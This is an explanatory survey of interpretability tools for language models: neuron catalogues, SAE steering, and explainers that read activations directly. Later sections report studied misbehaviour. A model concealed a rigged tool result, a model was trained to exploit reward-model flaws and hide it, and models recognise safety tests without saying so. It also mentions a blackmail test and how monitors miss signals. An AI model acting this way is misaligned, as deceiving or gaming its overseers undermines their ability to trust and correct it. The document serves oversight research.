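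Goodfire's interface was the most similar to Monitor. Users could chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and steer it using features from a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at layer 19. They could set a feature anywhere between its highest recorded activation and the negative of that value. Steering left unchanged the part of the stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Goodfire found that some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. One feature was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required changing several, because the autoencoder had near-duplicate features.

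Goodfire had Claude describe each feature using texts from its whole range of activation, not just those that activated it most strongly. Goodfire tested the descriptions against texts that didn't activate the feature, as is usual, and also used a harder test in which a language model had to pick out a feature's text from among texts for features with similar descriptions. Most scoring methods lack such near misses. However, Claude had trouble describing many of the most influential features. These are often active on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude described the tokens instead of the information about the context that the model stores there.

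| Interface | Units | Source of descriptions | Steering | Available to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's neuron viewer | Neurons of GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | None | Code, descriptions and activations |
| Monitor | Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Transluce's fine-tuned explainer | Fixes the activations of chosen neurons | Code, descriptions, and weights of an 8B explainer and a simulator |
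| Neuronpedia | Mostly dictionary features, about 40 models | Varies, named on the page | Features or custom directions | Code, data and a programming interface |
| Goodfire's interface | Features of one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Claude | Sets features within a fixed range | Withdrawn; dictionaries for two later models |

Goodfire filtered out many harmful features before release, though safety researchers could request them separately. This was a sensible precaution for a public chat tool, but it meant that users could not conclude from an empty search that Llama lacked a feature for a dangerous topic.

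Goodfire had withdrawn the demonstration and its programming interface by February 2026. By then it had publicly released two newer dictionaries, announced in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and Neuronpedia hosts the one for the larger model. Researchers can therefore still study those features, but they cannot repeat an experiment in the original interface.

### Whether Monitor still works

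Dasdan and colleagues used scripts to control the Monitor website and collect data for their study, which they published in June 2026 and revised in October. The site became unstable under the sustained traffic, so they needed several attempts to get usable results and had to give up their plan to run each prompt repeatedly. Someone asking a few questions by hand would put much less strain on the site.

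Most of Transluce's recent activity is on other projects, though it has not abandoned Monitor's code. In August 2026, its GitHub page listed Monitor's repository as last updated on 16 March and Docent's on 28 July. Transluce has also developed other ways to question a model about its internals. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for this purpose, which people can try online.

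If the public site closed, others could run Monitor themselves from its published code. They would still depend on outside companies, because Transluce's instructions require OpenAI and Anthropic accounts and access to Llama's weights. The linter also uses GPT-4o-mini and an OpenAI embedding model, so a copy would need changes if OpenAI retired either one.

### Studies of people using such interfaces

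Transluce has published case studies with Monitor, but no controlled comparison of how well people understand Llama with and without it. User studies of related tools give some idea of what people find useful.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for dictionary features of Gemma-2-2B that uses descriptions from Neuronpedia. Twelve computer science students, all with some knowledge of SAEs, spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. Their average rating for each part of the interface was above 4 out of 5. Steering averaged 4.58, although one participant noted that it sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful.

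These ratings show that people with the right background liked the interface. They are weak evidence that the interface led the students to correct conclusions, because the students had no other tool to compare it with and the results come only from questionnaires and interviews. The paper's worked example is more informative. A user found two features related to superheroes and tested both with new names. One was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, so the user concluded that it responds to characters from entertainment franchises rather than to heroes in general. Being able to test the feature immediately made it easy to correct the description.

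*Neural Transparency*, from the MIT Media Lab, tested an interface that displays traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy while users design a chatbot's personality. In the online study of 80 people, a control group used a plain chatbot. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) presented a later version in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, where the display changes with each turn of a conversation. They found that seeing the activations improved users' judgement of how the chatbot's behaviour was drifting.

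This is the best evidence that information from inside a model can help ordinary users, but it comes from a much simpler display than Monitor's. Karny and colleagues chose six traits in advance and found a direction for each by comparing activations under opposing behaviours. Users had only six labels to track, and none was an explainer's guess about an individual neuron.

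## What the experiments run with Monitor show

When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often wrongly answers 9.11. For this question, Monitor's linter displayed clusters of active neurons whose descriptions concern the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. These clusters suggest that the model may make the mistake because it treats the decimals as dates or verses, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

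Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface*, Transluce's write-up of the tool. They gave Llama 1,280 comparison questions and measured its accuracy with different sets of neurons fixed at zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55% |
| Random sets | 54–57% |
| 500 that match "Bible verses" | 76% |
| Sets for other concepts found by the linter | 55–76% |
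| Concepts combined | 79% in Transluce's table, 77% in its text |

Suppressing the Bible neurons reduced the error rate from 45% to 24%, removing nearly half of the errors. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) describes this as reducing the error rate by 21%, but the drop was 21 percentage points.

With 1,280 independent questions, the standard error of a score near 55% would be about 1.4 points, and the random sets differ by up to 3 points. A gain of 21 points is therefore well outside the noise, but noise could explain the gap between 77% and 79% and the small advantage of the combined set over Bible verses alone. If verses and dates were separate distractions, suppressing both should have helped noticeably more than suppressing one. Perhaps the searches for different concepts returned many of the same neurons, or the remaining errors have another cause.

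### From higher accuracy to Bible verses

To conclude from these results that Llama misreads decimals as verses, one has to accept that:

1. zeroing these 500 neurons raises accuracy;
2. the gain depends on which neurons they are, not only on how many;
3. the neurons respond to something verse-like in the questions;
4. they cause errors by making Llama order the numbers as verses;
5. the same is true of decimals outside the test.

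The experiment measures the first point directly. But zero is not a neutral value for every neuron. Arora and colleagues mostly used average activations in their own ablations, because setting units to zero can create activity patterns that don't normally occur in the model.

The random sets support the second point only weakly. They contain about one neuron in a thousand, and most neurons are nearly inactive in any one conversation, so zeroing a random set should do very little. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several models performed almost normally with 15% of their neurons switched off at random. Switching off one in a thousand could cause a substantial drop in performance if the researchers chose neurons that work together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that altering just five neurons was enough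 to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct useless at predicting text. Neurons differ so much in importance that zeroing almost any set chosen for being active is likely to have more effect than zeroing a random one.

The linter's other concepts are a better comparison, because Transluce chose their neurons in the same way. At least one of these sets of neurons left accuracy at 55%, so choosing neurons through the linter does not guarantee a large gain.

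The third point depends on the descriptions being accurate, but some neurons described as Bible-related are active on text unrelated to the Bible. If these neurons respond to pairs of numbers in general, suppressing them might well improve the answers, but "Bible verses" would be the wrong description of what Llama was doing.

Accuracy is weak evidence on the fourth point because the questions have only two possible answers, so anything that makes Llama less likely to choose 9.11 will raise its score. In the state-capitals experiment, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capital of a different state, a much more specific result that few other explanations would have predicted.

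### Controls that would separate the explanations

Transluce names three alternatives to the verse explanation. One is that suppression helps by removing distracting activity, whatever it is about. To test this, one could zero 500 neurons that have unrelated descriptions but are in the same layers and equally active on the same tokens. If accuracy also rose to about 76%, the biblical descriptions would be irrelevant.

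In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. It was right 55% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations as it read the same kind of question was right 95% of the time. Llama may therefore have enough information to compare two numbers without using it in the answer, and removing interference might be all it needs to answer correctly. Yuchi and colleagues did not test this, and they point out that their classifier shows what the activations contain but not what the model uses.

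Another alternative is that the Bible neurons also take part in comparing numbers. Zeroing them would then change the comparison itself. Questions on which the verse order and the decimal order agree would help here:

| Question | Larger decimal | Later verse | Number with fewer digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
| 9.1 or 9.15 | 9.15 | 9.15 | 9.1 |
| 9.8 or 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 | Neither |

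If the neurons only make Llama mistakenly order the numbers like verses, zeroing them should improve accuracy on the top-row question and barely affect the other two. If they contribute to number comparison in general, accuracy on the other two should change as well. The middle row also helps detect whether zeroing the neurons just makes Llama prefer the number with fewer digits, which would look like better arithmetic on every question like "9.8 or 9.11?"

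The order of the numbers matters too. Yuchi and colleagues found that two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose whichever number came second, which gave them scores close to 50%. A baseline of 55% could similarly result from a fixed habit unrelated to the size of the numbers.

Transluce's remaining concern is that it found and tested the concepts on the same examples. Luck in choosing the best of several concepts can't explain a 21-point gain, but a concept suggested by 9.11 might work only for numbers that look like familiar dates or verses. Choosing the neurons using one set of numbers and testing them on another would address this.

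The new set should include pairs such as 9.8 and 9.75. No book of the Bible has 75 verses in its ninth chapter, and 9.75 is not a date, but a model that compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would still wrongly choose 9.75 as the larger number. If suppressing the Bible neurons corrected this mistake just as often, the neurons would be more likely to reflect a general tendency to compare decimals this way than anything about scripture.

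Dasdan and colleagues propose similar tests for a related idea about moral questions, which they call the vocabulary trap. In it, incidental wording activates associated neurons, which change the model's verdict even though nothing morally relevant has changed. They recommend rewording the question to see whether the answer changes, then altering the suspected neurons alongside a matched control for general disruption. For decimals, the reworded question could use "nine and eight tenths" or add a unit such as metres. If the verse explanation is right, wording that looks less like a verse reference should reduce both the activity of the Bible neurons and the errors.

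*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons in general. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing each finding against explicit rival hypotheses.

### Later work on the same error

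*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization rather than to verses. A model often receives 9.11 as the three tokens "9", "." and "11", so it compares 11 with the last token of the other number. Llama can make that comparison. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, and it picked the larger one between 92% and 97% of the time, depending on the digit's position.

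Sandoval found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's error with 9.8 and 9.11 depended on the format of the prompt. Llama consistently answered the same question incorrectly in one format and correctly in another. Using a copy of Monitor, Sandoval looked up neurons that were active on "9.11" and found that most had similar activations in the two formats. The most active one had an activation of 1.68 when Llama answered correctly and 1.80 when it didn't. The activity of such neurons therefore can't be the whole cause of the error, although a later part of the model may use it differently in each format.

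Sandoval then chose eight neurons that were more active in the failing format. Setting them to zero or negative values did not fix the answer, and neither did shifting them towards their activations in the working format. Eight is far fewer than Transluce's 500, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. Replacing the output of the attention block in layer 10 with its output from the working format did fix the answer. Monitor describes only MLP neurons, so a user would not have found this by reading its clusters.

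Neither the verse explanation nor the tokenization explanation fully accounts for which number pairs Llama got wrong. It made errors on 9.8 and 9.11, and on 10.9 and 10.11, but correctly compared 8.7 and 8.12, and 3.4 and 3.25, in both formats. Both explanations also predict errors on the pairs it got right. For example, verse 8:12 comes after 8:7, and 12 is larger than 7.

These results need a careful replication. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials per format, but the model ran without randomness, so repeating a prompt adds almost no information. A comparison of several models gives error rates such as 95% from ten runs each, which is impossible. The question-and-answer format fails in the main text but works in an appendix. The dependence on format is easy to check, and worth checking before basing any explanation on a single wording.

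### Whether Llama knows Nicholas Carlini

Transluce also used Monitor to look for knowledge that Llama does not express. When asked "Who is Nicholas Carlini?", Llama answers that it doesn't know him, but neurons whose descriptions mention cybersecurity are active. Carlini is a computer scientist known for research on the security of machine learning, so these descriptions are related to his field.

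This is good evidence of an association between the name and the subject, but not of stored facts about the person. If "Carlini" often appears near words such as "attack" in the training text, the name could activate security neurons even if Llama can't name any of Carlini's papers. To show knowledge, Llama would have to answer questions that someone who knew only the field could not, such as where Carlini studied.

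Asking Llama for a guess also works, so an ordinary user can bring out the association without Monitor. Monitor could still help users notice that a guess is worth asking for.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) show why it can be misleading to remove Llama's refusal and treat what it says next as the answer the refusal was hiding. They sorted players, films, songs and cities by whether Google's Gemma 2 models could recall facts about them, then looked for dictionary features active almost exclusively on the known names or on the unknown ones.

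Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals overall. But when the researchers asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent an answer instead of declining. They found similar but weaker effects in Llama 3.1 8B.

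Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known entities suppress a default refusal. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that, in Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering still works on this wrong answer.

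An answer given after someone suppresses a refusal may therefore be recalled, inferred from the name or made up. A useful control would be to ask about invented people with similar names and count how often security neurons are active for them too. Estimating how often active neurons indicate a person's actual field would also take many more real names than Transluce's two examples, Carlini and Torralba.

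### Alice and Bob, and other ways to steer

The Alice and Bob example demonstrates steering with neurons chosen by their descriptions. A change in the text is direct evidence that the neurons affect the output. Showing that the descriptions helped identify the right neurons would also require altering equally active neurons with other descriptions and having a judge compare the texts without knowing which neurons were altered for each. If the aim were to change only Alice, the judge should also check that Bob stayed the same.

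AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how often steering fails and what else it damages, which an example chosen for display can't show. A judge model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A single 0 makes the final score 0, so a text that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the user's request scores 0.

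Wu and colleagues found that steering with dictionary features did worse than simple alternatives, and that prompting the model to include the concept was much more effective. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels and a poor choice of features partly explain this result. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, and used those tags as labels. With labels from several of the forums, steering performed close to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Steering still did not match prompting overall, although the gap in the rating for the concept itself mostly closed.

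They found that dropping the step that checked a feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference to steering, which is encouraging for anyone who chooses units by what activates them. But these were dictionary features in the residual stream, which may be easier to steer than MLP neurons. In the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Transluce's descriptions of Llama's neurons identified the steered text only slightly more often than guessing would.

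Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for testing a label than for running a product. The same seems true of Monitor. Users can ask for a kinder Alice, and developers can train a model to compare numbers better. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on Yuchi and colleagues' mixed-notation questions from 55% to 96%. Transluce used different questions, so this gain is not directly comparable with the rise from 55% to 76% it got by suppressing 500 neurons, but it suggests that suppressing neurons is more useful for investigating an error than for fixing it.

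## Explainers that read activation vectors directly

A catalogue misses concepts that have no unit of their own, such as "red" in Gemma, which is spread over several neurons with other labels. So researchers have also trained explainers that take a whole activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token, and describe what it contains.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies both approaches to one conversation. A user gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had given a different answer.

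An analysis with dictionary features produced a graph of labelled units, including "ends in 91", which was active on the original problem, and "ends in 92", which was active on the tool's output. A list of neurons from Monitor would be similar but much longer, and the reader would have to work out what the labels mean together. The direct explainer produced sentences indicating that Opus had worked out 491 before the tool ran. These sentences mentioned deception only at the token where Opus misreported the result. The researchers then checked this account against the graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the answer.

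### Training on labelled features

In Llama-3.1-8B, a residual-stream vector has the same number of dimensions as a token's input embedding, so researchers can put an activation into a prompt in place of a token. The explainer Transluce released for this model completes the sentence "At layer 15, … encodes", with the vector in place of the ellipsis.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues trained several such explainers on SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer learned to take a feature's direction as input and produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. Those labels came from exemplars, but a trained explainer can describe a new vector without exemplars.

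They tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training, on full activations from web text, and on the difference between two activations, such as those for "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". To check whether the descriptions were made up, they had a simulator predict from each one how closely the activations on other texts would align with the vector.

| Source of the description | Agreement with label | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, full activations | Simulation score, differences |
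| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 0.770 | 0.446 | 0.493 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.703 | 0.406 | 0.211 | 0.123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 0.401 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.210 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.585 | 0.337 | 0.389 | 0.185 |
| Neuronpedia's label | 1 | 0.433 | – | – |

Transluce's released explainer is built on Llama-3-8B. According to its model card, it can explain any direction in the residual stream, and the results in the table modestly support this claim. On full activations, training raised the score by only 0.06 over the best of five untrained attempts. The card's sample code passes in a random vector, and the explainer produces a phrase for it without any warning that the vector is meaningless.

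When describing features, the trained explainer scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels. Training also needs few labels, since Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the total.

Li and colleagues argue that models explain themselves better than other models do. But Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, so having similar activations may matter more than being the same model. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also improved from 0.126 to 0.338 on full activations when the researchers first trained a map from the smaller model's activations to its own.

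Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments, where a wrong answer is easy to detect. For example, an explainer had to predict how Qwen3-8B's output would change if an activation from another sentence replaced one of its own. As the explainer, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64% of the time after training and 5% before, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B was right 54% of the time. They still advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

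### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

Transluce's *Predictive Concept Decoders* makes explanations easier to check by limiting what the explainer receives. Huang and colleagues split the work between an encoder and a decoder. At each token, the encoder compares an activation from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps the 16 that match best. The decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trained weights, receives only these concepts and a question about the model. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

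The encoder and decoder learn together from 48-token web passages. Llama processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder reads the activations at the last 16 of these, and the decoder predicts the remaining 16 tokens of the passage. The decoder doesn't see the earlier text, so it can predict well only if the concepts carry useful information. In one training run, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being active. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that revives inactive concepts.

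They then trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its user, reserving gender and age for testing. With enough training text, the decoder was about as accurate on these two attributes as a similar decoder that receives the full activations. The restriction to 16 concepts reduced performance on some more complex tasks.

Huang and colleagues used Transluce's neuron-description method to describe every concept, so people can look up the concepts behind an answer. In one example, a system message says that the user has "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The decoder's task is to identify the gender Llama has inferred for the user. Two relevant concepts are described as being about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appears in the conversation. These concepts probably respond to something broader, such as men in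 general, and their strongest exemplars happened to contain those names. Tracing an answer back to its concepts therefore has the same problem as using a catalogue of neurons, because the descriptions can be too narrow.

In another example, Llama's refusal of a harmful request cites the user's safety, but the decoder's answer cites legal liability. Concepts whose descriptions mention liability are active, which makes it less likely that the decoder's answer is fabricated but does not show that liability caused the refusal. Suppressing those concepts and checking whether Llama still refuses would test this directly. Huang and colleagues call such uses speculative.

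### Turning an activation into text and back

Explainers that learn from labels or known answers depend on researchers already knowing what some activations contain. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need this for its main training. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. They report the quality of the reconstruction as

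variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.40 and the reconstructor's error is 0.12, the variance explained is 0.70.

Both models start as copies of the subject model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer being explained. An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with supervised training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer then wrote several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones that gave the best reconstructions, which raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

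Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries under instructions to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The explanations may sound like accounts of a model's reasoning partly because the verbalizer learned from examples written that way.

The two models could develop a private code that allows accurate reconstruction from unreadable text. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To test for a code in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

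### False claims in readable explanations

An explanation can be readable and good enough to reconstruct the activation vector, yet still contain false statements. For example, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written the second line, the NLA's explanation described a comic verse about a rabbit, but it also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which are not in the prompt.

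To test whether the rabbit was part of a plan, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the residual stream. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time.

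Adding a "mouse" direction might make that word more likely in any text, so a different experiment is better evidence. The researchers gave Opus a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even numbers and asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit named no number. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

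For a broader check, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the claims that explanations made about the input text and judged whether they were true. A substantial share were false, and further training did not reduce that share. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

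These checks work because anyone can compare the claims with the input. Claims about what the model is planning or assuming can't be checked that way. The strongest support for such a claim came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language.

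### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a safety test, and their output doesn't always mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in NLA explanations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript if at least one explanation indicated that Opus was treating the situation as a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its output.

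Each of the 50 explanations could be a false alarm. If one explanation in 1,000 were wrongly flagged, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the famous brain-scan result to the same problem, a failure to correct for many comparisons.

Anthropic's researchers therefore ran the same procedure on real coding sessions, where it flagged two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. They also rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. This makes the NLA useful for comparing evaluations, but the researchers caution against treating a rate of 20% as the model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested.

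### What direct explainers gain and lose

An audit of a deliberately misaligned model gives the best evidence that direct explainers can find something an SAE misses. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. Its habits included adding chocolate to recipes. Auditing agents with an SAE found features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them. Agents with an NLA could identify the underlying cause, even without access to the model's training data.

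However, the NLA's verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights may already have contained information about the flaws. That information is useful in an audit, but it makes it harder to tell what a particular activation contained. The layer also affected the descriptions, which mentioned specific habits but not reward models when the NLA was trained on a later layer.

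A user who doubts a neuron's description can check it against the neuron's exemplars, but an NLA's text comes with no exemplars. The researchers also can't tell which part of an activation led to a phrase, and they warn that the verbalizer could draw inferences that go beyond the activation. When an explainer answers questions, the question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers to answer questions, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10%, and one answer included a made-up reason about memorable brand names.

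Direct explainers also take more compute to use. A catalogue takes a lot of compute to build, but searching it afterwards takes little, whereas an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider this impractical for transcripts longer than roughly that. For an NLA that reads activations from one layer of Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs (576 GPU-hours).

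Both organisations are nevertheless moving in this direction. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, describes Transluce's plan to train an assistant model on a large collection of experiments on a subject model, so that it can answer questions such as whether the subject model has an objective it would not disclose. The assistant would also turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it, giving users something to check besides the answer.

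Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from seeking a complete account of neural networks to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future pre-release audits to check whether a model recognises tests without mentioning them.

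One reason for this caution is that the NLA can miss signals. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected Opus's awareness of the test less often than Opus openly wrote about it. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even explanations of tokens next to it did not mention a test.
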